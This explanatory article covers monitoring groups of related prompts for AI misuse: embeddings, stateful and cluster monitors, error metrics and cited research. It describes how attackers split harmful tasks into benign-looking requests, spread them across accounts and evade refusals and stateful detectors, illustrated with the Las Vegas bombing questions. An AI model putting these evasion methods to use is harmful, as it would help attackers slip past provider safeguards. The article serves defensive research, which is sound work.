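# Triggering security actions on groups of related prompts instead of single prompts

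## Prompts, embeddings and the unit a safeguard judges

Companies that sell access to large AI models check customers' requests for signs of misuse, mostly one at a time. Some requests look suspicious only when seen alongside others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Many office workers could have written it, but Anthropic has seen slight variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company interprets that pattern as a sign that someone is collecting answers from its Claude models to train another model.

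The proposal is for a provider to turn each prompt into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and watch for groups of points whose relationship meets a set condition. A matching group triggers a security action, such as a refusal or human review, even if no prompt in the group would have triggered one alone. The main targets are high-risk applications, meaning uses of a model that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

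### How a monitor scores a request

A monitor is a model or rule that scores traffic for signs of misuse. It usually runs as a separate classifier on the main model's inputs and outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this setup standard for frontier models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a language model judge reads the incoming request and the main model's existing context, then returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request.

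Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the data-analyst prompt scores 0.05. The ten-thousandth copy also scores 0.05, because this is a single-prompt monitor, which judges each request without any record of other requests. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one.

### Turning text into points

To use such a record, a stateful monitor needs a quick way to find earlier requests that resemble the new one. It can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called an encoder produces to represent texts. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested four encoders, whose embeddings ranged from 768 to 4,096 numbers in length. Two of the four could process at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at once, far fewer than a long working session with an AI agent contains.

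The meaning of "close together" depends on how developers trained the encoder. An encoder trained to bring similar passages together places paraphrases side by side, while one trained for search may place a question next to its answer. Both can detect similarities that word counts miss. Galinkin and Sablotny point out that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals, use much the same mix of words as ordinary prompts but have different embeddings.

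The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

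Take three prompts with embeddings of only three numbers each: $a=(1,2,2)$, $b=(4,2,4)$ and $c=(2,-2,1)$. Their lengths are 3, 6 and 3.

- $\cos(a,b)=(4+4+8)/18\approx 0.89$
- $\cos(b,c)=(8-4+4)/18\approx 0.44$
- $\cos(a,c)=(2-4+2)/9=0$

With a cosine threshold of 0.65, $a$ and $b$ count as close and $c$ stands apart from both. By straight-line distance, however, $c$ lies 4.2 from $a$ and 5.4 from $b$, so its nearest neighbour is $a$, even though their cosine is zero. The measures differ because of the length of $b$. If all three vectors are scaled to length 1, the two measures rank neighbours identically. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast filter built on embeddings, justifies such scaling on the grounds that it makes decisions depend more on meaning than on prompt length or word frequency. Galinkin and Sablotny tried both measures for looking up similar prompts and got very poor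 results from straight-line distance.

A cluster is a set of prompts whose embeddings lie close together, according to a stated measure and threshold. A cluster trigger is a rule that starts a security action when a cluster, rather than a single prompt, meets a condition.

### From one prompt to many accounts

The smallest unit a safeguard can judge is a single prompt. Judging prompts one at a time requires no memory of earlier ones, which suits customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts or answers. The older safeguards for these customers screened only individual requests, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

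A safeguard can also judge a whole conversation. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) argue that current guardrails judge single turns, while many attacks unfold over a whole exchange. They treat a conversation as a path through representation space and test whether the path's shape reveals hostile intent early. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, also judge the conversation, but with a simpler method. After each of Claude's answers, their system appends a short instruction, and Claude returns a compact assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. A conversation monitor needs little extra storage because the earlier turns are still in the main model's working memory when the check runs. The typical monitor that Brown and colleagues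 describe also judges the conversation whenever the context includes earlier turns.

When the unit is the account, the safeguard judges everything one customer sends across separate conversations. The provider has to keep a record tied to an identity for some time, which lets the monitor compare a request with the account's past. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions stolen company credentials as a case that is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief's request can look just like an employee's, so detecting the theft depends on spotting activity that is unusual for that account.

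This need for a record has become a commercial dispute. Anthropic decided to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it predicted that customers would dislike the rule. It still called retention essential against attacks that "span multiple requests". OpenAI previewed a system that would work without retention. Anthropic has since moved the record to the customer's own cloud storage under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. The prompts and answers are encrypted with the customer's keys, and on Anthropic's side only automated monitoring systems can read them, as Pogorelec reports.

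The largest unit is the cluster across accounts, and it is the only one in which the data-analyst campaign is visible. A campaign is all the requests that serve one actor's harmful aim, from however many accounts. At this level, the monitor compares each request with recent traffic from all accounts. For every cluster, Brown and colleagues keep its centre, which is a list of numbers, and a deduplicated buffer of suspicious earlier requests and their scores. The buffer holds text because a judge has to read the requests side by side to work out what they add up to. A provider that runs such a system therefore stores pieces of many customers' conversations in one place, which is a good deal more than account histories require.

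### What gets the score, what trips the trigger, what the action falls on

Calling a safeguard "cluster-based" does not specify what unit it uses at each stage, and the unit can change between stages. The system of Brown and colleagues scores each request individually. A high score on the current request can trigger a review, and so can a cluster that has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts. A second language model then reads the collected evidence, and the system allows or refuses the current request. It takes no action against the other accounts in the cluster at that point.

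A provider could keep the same scoring and trigger but suspend every account in the cluster instead. An innocent customer whose request landed in that cluster would then lose the service rather than a single answer. So people who object that cluster triggers are unfair may really be objecting to one choice of target.

| System | What gets a score | What trips the trigger | What the action falls on |
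|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues | The current request with its context | The cluster, or a high score on the current request | The current request, which the system allows or refuses |
| Self-assessment, from Zhang and colleagues | The conversation | The conversation | The conversation, with a priority for human review |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as Pogorelec describes them | Stored conversations | A pattern across requests | A case file for the customer's security team, without prompts or answers |

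### Embedding filters that still judge one prompt

A safeguard can use embeddings and still judge each prompt on its own, rather than trigger on a cluster. A common design stores the embeddings of known bad prompts in a database and compares each new prompt with them. Galinkin and Sablotny built one from 1,580 known jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, and judged each new prompt by its nearest entries. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* is a commercial version that compares each prompt with the customer's lists of allowed and denied phrases, at a default similarity threshold of 0.65. *Reflex-Guard* trains a classifier on embeddings instead of looking up stored ones. The harmful and benign "clusters" in its discussion section are regions of the embedding space, not groups of requests that arrived together.

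A cluster trigger's verdict on a prompt can depend on what other customers sent that day, while a library filter's does not. The data-analyst prompt would pass a jailbreak library however often it arrived, because it resembles no jailbreak. Library filters are good at catching reused attacks that somebody has already found and labelled, and a provider can run one alongside a cluster trigger.

### Measuring errors

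The false positive rate is the share of innocent units that a monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful units that it catches. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Published figures count different units. Galinkin and Sablotny count prompts. On their evaluation set, looking up the single nearest entry caught 88% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of innocent prompts, while a classifier trained on another encoder's embeddings caught 78% and flagged 0.9%. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed jailbreak does compared with a false alarm.

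Zhang and colleagues count conversations. Self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. Unlike the other 78%, this figure measures agreement with another monitor, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

Brown and colleagues use different units for their two metrics. Their false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the system refused something, and their recall is the share of campaigns in which it refused at least one harmful request. A campaign can therefore count as caught even if the attacker had already collected several useful answers, so they also report how many steps the attacker completed before the first refusal.

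In the harder test, benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one (for instance, 27,200 to 272), a base rate of about 1%. At that mix, one setting had a false positive rate of 1.47%, so about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations received a refusal, which is more than the total number of harmful conversations. A public service with millions of ordinary users would presumably have a much lower base rate.

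### Where the proposal comes from

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which the company's Alignment Science team published in 2025, contains an early general statement of the case for monitoring groups of prompts. It lists open problems that team members thought important, not work in progress. In the part on adaptive defences, the team says that people tend to treat defence as something to finish before a model's release, which leaves safeguards static while attackers adapt. One suggested remedy is "inter-query defenses". The team argues that an adversary will probably try many prompts before one works, or will need many harmful outputs to complete a malicious task, so researchers could develop methods to monitor "sets of queries, rather than individual ones". These methods would have to pick suspicious subsets out of a much larger mass of queries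 and infer high-level tasks from low-level subtasks.

The passage does not mention embeddings or clusters, propose a particular action once a set looks suspicious, or report an experiment. Its mention of subtasks does point towards split tasks, in which someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), with Davis Brown as first author, came closer to a working system. It tested a stateful monitor that reasons over many independent inputs to find clusters of harmful ones, but split tasks could still often get past it. The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues combined embeddings, clusters that update as requests arrive, and a trigger that can refuse a request while the campaign is still running. Anthropic has said that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires data that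 it can correlate across time and accounts. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards look for patterns across requests, though Pogorelec's description of them does not mention embeddings.

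## The argument for judging prompts together

The case for triggering on groups of prompts rests on five premises:

1. Some harms exist only in a combination of answers, none of which is harmful by itself.
2. Innocent people also make each of the requests in the combination.
3. No improvement to a single-prompt monitor can therefore separate an attacker's requests from theirs.
4. Related requests, taken together, carry evidence that none of them carries alone.
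5. The provider can see enough of the related requests together to use that evidence.

The evidence for the first two is fairly good. The third holds only in a narrower form than stated here, and the fifth is the easiest to doubt.

### Harms that appear only in combination

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave the idea a formal shape. A jailbreaker wants one forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't. What they call an inferential adversary only wants to end up knowing something, and can get there by asking permitted questions and reasoning from the answers. Success then comes in degrees. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question probability $p_0$ before the exchange and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

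$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02. Both rises are ninefold, but after the second the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

The experiments used small open models to question a larger one about hazardous biology and chemistry. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreaking method. It also triggered the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15.

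Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed something similar for finished work. They tried to get models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. Neither model they used succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, because Claude 3 Opus refused and Llama 2 70B mostly lacked the skill. When Claude wrote sound code and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 43%, as judged by GPT-4. But in each of these cases Claude received only one ordinary programming question, so its provider had no related prompts to group.

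The effect persists with newer models. In the 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, a weaker model solved none of 12 tasks alone. It solved 64% of them when it sent GPT-5.2 one piece at a time and adapted each request to the previous answer. GPT-5.2 solved 44% when asked directly.

One objection is that the attacker might have succeeded without the strong model, or with a search engine. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the covert-adversaries benchmark, was designed to meet this objection. It measures uplift, which is the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the success rate of a weak, unguarded model alone. Uplift can only appear on questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong model refuses, and existing test sets had few such questions.

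So they made new ones. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, into more harmful questions on the same topics. Three filters followed:

- Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which stood in for a check that it was correct. This left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
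- Two weak models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five.

The team kept 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and made 15 more on cybersecurity. Across ten models, scores on the new biology questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general biology ability, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP questions.

GPT-5 got about 1% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A small Qwen model that split each question, asked GPT-5 the parts and combined the answers got 45%, or 51% after some training in how to split. The same small model scored between 28% and 33% when working only from its own answers, so GPT-5 added roughly 15 to 20 points. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model would answer anyway, which suggests that the gain came from getting past refusals and not merely from asking more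 questions.

The sceptic is still partly right about attackers who have better models. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. As open models improve, providers can prevent fewer harms by withholding answers.

### Innocent people who need the same help

A benign lookalike is an innocent request for the same help that a split task needs. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite an OpenAI threat report on people who sought remote jobs under false identities and used a model to write cover letters and answer interview questions, but nearly everyone who asks for a cover letter is an honest job seeker.

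Sun, Zhao and colleagues collected lookalikes on a larger scale in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). They broke 91 tasks that models refuse outright into 365 operations, each a piece of functionality with its own automatic test. They then gathered 11,393 innocent requests for the same operations, about 31 for each.

That number is weak evidence of how often harmful tasks split this cleanly, because the team admitted a task only if a single-prompt classifier ought to allow every piece. Other evidence suggests that many tasks split badly. On the biology benchmark, ordinary refusals blocked more than half of the sub-questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 42% and GPT-5 answering 48%. Still, the attack on GPT-5 reached 45%, presumably because an attacker doesn't need every piece. Providers need a group trigger least for the tasks that split badly.

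### How far a single prompt can take a monitor

If an attacker and a student send the same text, a single-prompt monitor has to give both the same score, however good it is.

The monitor could still refuse some of these requests to keep the attacker from completing the task. The tasks of Sun and colleagues need four operations on average. If a monitor refuses 1% of requests for each operation at random, the attacker gets all four answers with probability $0.99^4\approx 0.96$. To lower that probability to one half, the monitor would have to refuse about 16% of the requests, including 16% of the innocent ones.

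Glukhov and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from the theory of leakage. They consider a safeguard that caps leakage by sometimes returning an empty reply. If one answer could leak at most 0.5 and the cap is 0.1, the model can answer at most a fifth of the time, and an innocent person gets a fifth of the usual benefit. A safeguard with no record of earlier questions must also assume there may have been some. To guarantee the same cap over ten independent answers, it must limit each one to 0.01, so the model can answer only 2% of the time.

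However, attackers and innocent people rarely send identical texts, so it helps to measure how well a monitor can distinguish them from a single prompt. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, counting ties as half. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Neither rate depends on how common harmful prompts are, so a monitor with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare.

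Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, could distinguish prompts derived from their harmful questions from prompts derived from ordinary WMDP questions. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreak prompts and 0.60, not far above guessing, for the pieces of split questions. After they trained it on a fifth of the prompts, including examples of the same attacks it would face, the AUCs rose to 0.89 and 0.76. In Llama 3 8B's internal representations, the jailbreak prompts were close to refused questions, while most of the pieces were among the questions that models answer. Splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look more innocent.

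An AUC of 0.76 is better than chance, which counts against the third premise as stated. Better training did help a single-prompt monitor separate the two groups. But the innocent prompts in this test came from different questions, so the classifier could learn differences in subject matter. That advantage should mostly disappear with benign lookalikes, which ask for the same thing as the attackers' prompts. The defensible version of the premise is that better training can improve a single-prompt monitor, but can't enable it to distinguish attackers' requests from the same requests made by other people.

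### A buffer for each account

To test whether related requests carry extra evidence, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues judged accounts instead of single prompts. They first gave a classifier each account's most recent requests. This worked when a large share of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker had sent so many innocent requests that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent.

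The second design keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones. The trained Llama Guard scores each request as it arrives, and the system stores up to 30 of the account's highest-scoring prompts in a buffer. A judge model reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labels the account harmful or benign. A harmful label blocks further requests. The simulated accounts had 10 to 400 earlier requests.

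How much the buffer helped depended on the judge. It raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model did worse than Llama Guard on single prompts but better on groups of thirty. This roughly fits the fourth premise, since the extra evidence lies in how the requests fit together and a judge has to reason to find it.

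Innocent requests still dilute the evidence in this design. An AUC of 0.76 means that, on average, about 24% of innocent prompts score higher than a harmful piece. In an account with 40 requests, that is about nine prompts, so an average piece stays in the buffer. With 400 requests, it is about 95, so an average piece doesn't make the top 30. High volume also tends to make innocent users look more suspicious, because the 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless prompts will usually score higher than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

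The team set each system to a recall of 90% and measured precision, the share of flags that are correct. As the harmful share of requests fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 400, precision without the buffer fell from 15.6% to 0.4%. With the buffer, it started at 18.7% and ended at 18.4%, with a dip to 13% in between. Precision therefore held up far better under dilution with the buffer, but more than four in five flags were still wrong. The paper calls the share of wrong flags a false positive rate, but the figures are one minus precision, so they are shares of flags, not of innocent users. The team concludes that dilution could still raise false alarms significantly for every classifier it tried.

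### Reading one whole conversation

Some split tasks stay within a single conversation, so grouping their prompts takes no extra work. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested what the earlier turns add. They used 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had already split into 3 to 13 requests each, and 583 innocent counterparts. A Gemma 4 model played an AI agent that carried out the requests, and also made up the output of the agent's tools.

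One monitor received only the agent's current message. Another received everything up to that point, but still rated only the agent's current action. With the added context, the AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.952. When at most 10% of innocent conversations were falsely flagged, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from 78% to 94%.

The monitor without history did well here, much better than the prompt classifiers did on the biology benchmark. One likely reason is that it read what the agent was doing. A request to draft an email can look harmless even when the agent's description of the email does not. The model's replies may more easily provide some of the information people hope to get from history.

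The monitors often flagged conversations at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. This happened in 43% of harmful conversations for the history-reading monitor and 50% for the best monitor. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. On most models, monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and the harm never happened.

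Other work gives mixed results on whether more history helps. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) covers hateful picture stories made from innocuous-looking images, and its conversation-level monitor reached high recall with very few false positives. By contrast, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) extended the GradSafe detector from single prompts to conversations and found that it worked best on single turns. GradSafe looks for signs of unsafe prompts in a model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the model. Harmful and innocent cases became steadily harder to separate as the conversation window grew.

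Ozmen and Majumdar classify the shape of a conversation's path, and their results fall in between. Over six turns, their method had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a guard model that reads content, but only 32% of its flags were correct. Together with the account buffer results, this suggests that history helps a judge that can reason about how requests relate, but can overwhelm a detector that looks for a fixed signature.

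### Whether the provider sees enough

The account buffer works only if the provider can trace an attacker's requests to one account. An attacker can spread requests across several accounts, or across several providers so that no company has all of them. The attack in Jones and colleagues' flawed-code experiment is even harder for the provider to detect, because the harmful step happened on a model that the attacker could run privately.

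Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reply that extra accounts take money and effort, that providers could demand stronger proof of identity, and that switching between accounts may leave traces. They also point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, partly by banning the accounts involved. Monitoring across accounts, as in Brown and colleagues' 2026 system, relaxes the requirement further.

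Sun and colleagues accept that a monitor can stop an attack if it groups the attacker's requests correctly, but they worry about incorrect grouping. If the monitor splits one attack across several histories, the attack can get through, and if it merges unrelated innocent requests, they can look like an attack. Sun and colleagues also prove limits on what any monitor can do when it cannot link the accounts. Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on the attacker and the provider. It is most plausible for attackers who work from one account and don't realize that anyone might connect their questions.

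### The Las Vegas questions

Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, seems to have been such a person. On January 1, 2025, he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven other people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025). Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues open their paper with the case as an example of a harmful task split into requests that look benign. They mention questions about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

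The fuller list of questions looks more suspicious. According to Scripps News' *Investigators*, it included how much explosive he would need, whether a bullet would ignite it, and how to buy a gun without giving identifying information. A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) and got detailed answers to 21. ChatGPT refused the one about what ammunition would be sure to set off the material. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that some of what ChatGPT provided looked like content a model should "just shut down". A stricter single-prompt monitor might have blocked several more of the questions.

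The case also fits the first premise badly. OpenAI said ChatGPT had responded with information already available on the internet, and The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) noted that most search methods would turn it up. The uplift was mainly speed. The reporter had replies to all 22 questions in under eight minutes. But public availability may not settle who is responsible. OpenAI offered much the same defence over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation anyway, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

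TechSpot reported that he asked the questions over the course of an hour, so a monitor that read his conversation or kept a record of his account would probably have had them all. Choosing when a group rule should fire is harder. A rule that counts questions about exploding targets, guns and fireworks would have fired, but it would also fire on target shooters, since Tannerite, the brand he asked about, is a rifle target that explodes when shot.

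A narrower rule looks more reasonable. It could send an account to human review if, within a day, its user asks how much explosive to get, how to set it off and how to buy a gun anonymously, and the model refuses at least one of the questions. A target shooter has ordinary reasons to ask the first two questions but little reason to ask the third. This rule would probably have sent his account to review. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that he asked the questions the day before he rented the truck, and according to his log he collected it on December 28, so a reviewer would have had about four days to act.

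Such a rule is easy to write after seeing the police slides. Nobody has published how many innocent accounts would match it in a week, but crime novelists' accounts surely would. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said he didn't think the searches could have raised any flags beforehand. That seems about right for automatic refusal, which would have withheld facts that Livelsberger could find in an ordinary search. It seems too pessimistic about human review, and the benefit of a trigger here would have come from someone noticing him.

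Grouping the prompts by similarity might not have put the questions together, because one about fireworks law in Arizona and one about where to buy guns in Denver are not necessarily close in an embedding space. They belonged together because the same person asked them within an hour, for one purpose.

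## What relationship makes prompts a group

A cluster trigger needs a precise definition of how prompts must be related, and "similar" is too vague. Prompts can be near copies, fill one template with different details, share a topic, or cover different parts of one goal. The relationship chosen determines which misuse the trigger can catch and which innocent people it will also flag.

### Near-repetition

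An early detector of near-repetition protected image classifiers from attackers looking for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough that the classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can search for one by sending a long series of slightly different images and reading the labels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the detector, which relies on the close resemblance between the images in such a series.

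The detector keeps a history of each user's recent images, stored as embeddings of 256 numbers. Its encoder learned to place an image close to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of itself. When a new image with embedding $e$ arrives, the detector finds the $k$ nearest embeddings in the history, $e_1$ to $e_k$, and averages their straight-line distances from $e$:

$$d_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e-e_i\rVert$$

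If the average falls below a threshold, the provider treats the image as part of an attack and can close the account. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the threshold is 0.5. Distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 average 0.3, which triggers the detector. Distances of 0.2, 4 and 5 average about 3.1, so a user can send the same photo twice without triggering it.

Chen and colleagues set $k$, the number of neighbours, to 50. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1% of ordinary images, a larger $k$ allowed a looser threshold. But the gain levelled off at around 50, and the detector can't react until it has $k$ earlier images. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they triggered an average of 6,377 and 288 detections, or one per 51 images for both. The detector cleared the history after each detection, so it was reacting almost as soon as it had 50 images to compare. An attacker who lost an account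 at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Later tests, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), found that attackers can evade such detectors by adapting to them. Loosening the threshold to catch less obvious repeats also flags more innocent ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that express this trade-off.

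Repeated images can be innocent. For example, hundreds of stills from a security camera may show the same empty corridor. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses a second check to separate such repeats from attacks. An attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each image in response to the classifier's earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence scores follow a pattern over time. With this check, the false positive rate for sequences of images was at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing detector.

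The text embeddings of near-copies form a tight ball, with cosine similarities close to 1. A trigger that looks for such balls is suited to catching misuse by trial and error, such as rewording a refused request until one version gets through. The second check would also apply, because the rewording is a reaction to the refusal.

### Variants of one template

Prompts can form a group when they share a template and differ only in details such as names, numbers or subjects. One example is the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic saw tens of thousands of times. Requests for one scam message addressed to a thousand different people would be another. Grouping by template suits misuse that requires a large number of requests.

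Embeddings usually keep such variants together, at least when the fixed part is longer than the part that changes. Evidence comes from semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 synthetic prompts in which every answer that a similarity-based cache reused was wrong, because the prompts looked alike but required different answers. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains more generally that adding a constraint to a request changes the correct answer but hardly moves the request's embedding.

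That is a serious fault in a cache. It helps a template trigger because the variants stay in one group, but it also means the embedding contains little information about the parts that vary, and those parts can determine whether the group is harmful. A bank drafting a thousand emails to its own customers may use the same template as a fraudster drafting a thousand emails in the names of forty banks.

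A trigger could instead separate the fixed part of a prompt from the changing part and examine each. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* proposes a cache that works roughly this way. It groups prompts by structure and writes a small program for each group that builds the answer from the changing details. The cache could answer over 97% of prompts when only the details changed, with about 2% wrong, but only 84% when the phrasing changed as well. The method is therefore better at finding prompts that share a template than at finding people who ask for the same thing in their own words.

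### Shared topic

Prompts on one topic fill a broad region of the embedding space with no clear boundary, so the topic's limits depend on the similarity threshold. Ordinary embeddings are good at finding topics, but they can obscure other differences between texts. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) compares three short statements about seeing a film. Two that gave opposite opinions in similar words had a similarity of 0.821, while two that agreed in different words had a similarity of 0.718.

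A shared topic is a poor reason to refuse prompts, because nearly everyone who asks about a given disease, drug or type of explosive target is not an attacker. Topic groups are more useful for choosing which prompts to send to a slower judge. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one hazardous material might justify sending those questions for review.

Whether two texts count as similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) gives the example of customer messages, which a company could group by how the customers feel or by what they need. Many newer encoders accept an instruction that names the purpose, so a provider could try telling the encoder to ignore topic and compare something else. In the film example, an instruction to compare emotions put the agreeing statements closer together, but only slightly (0.829 versus 0.814).

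*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions more severely. An encoder told to find the passage containing the answer to a question ranked the right passage first 72% of the time. The success rate fell to 1.4% when the candidate texts also included a paraphrase of each question, which is very similar to the question but doesn't answer it. Adding unrelated questions instead only lowered the rate to 68.5%.

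Further training worked much better than instructions. After training on examples in which the paraphrase was a wrong choice, the encoder found the right passage 47% of the time when paraphrases were present, and its accuracy without them fell by less than two percentage points. This suggests that a provider who cares about a relationship other than closeness in meaning has to train for it. *Instruction Embedding* (2024) reports a similar result. An ordinary embedding gave two instructions for completely different tasks a similarity of 0.99, and two instructions for similar tasks 0.32. An embedding trained on task categories gave those pairs −0.03 and 0.83.

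### Complementary parts of one aim

The requests in a split task are related by what someone can do with the combined answers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, imagine someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings and resale marketplaces. The four requests may share no important words, and they cover four topics. A neighbour building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Each set of requests serves one aim, but an ordinary embedding tends to scatter both sets, placing the question about printing near other questions about printing.

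Detecting a task split across several prompts requires recognizing them as complementary parts. This is the hardest relationship to find because the plan that connects the parts may not appear in any of them, whereas prompts that nearly repeat each other or share a template have similar text.

In practice the scattering is only partial. Liao and colleagues took split tasks from an existing dataset and used each request to search for the others from the same task. MiniLM, a small ordinary encoder, found 69% of them among its ten nearest results, and 53% after a model had reworded the requests. The requests in such datasets evidently still carry much of their task's subject matter. A person who planned the requests by hand might leave less of it in them.

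The researchers then trained MiniLM to bring requests from the same task together, whatever their wording. The trained version, IntentAlign-MiniLM, found 77% of the original requests and 65% of the reworded ones, more than encoders over 25 times its size did.

They also looked for what causes errors in such a search. They mixed the requests into 50,000 real user messages and counted how often the nearest result came from the same task.

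| Added to the 50,000 messages | Ordinary MiniLM | IntentAlign-MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| All the requests from 24 other tasks | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Five close neighbours of each request that served other aims | 69.7% | 77.2% |

Adding unrelated traffic reduced accuracy only slightly, even in bulk. Adding requests that resembled the target but served another aim reduced it much more, and training for aim didn't remove the problem. With both kinds of requests added, the nearest result was correct for 88% to 96% of requests from innocent tasks, depending on the encoder, but for only 51% to 62% of requests from harmful tasks, which are the ones a trigger is meant to find.

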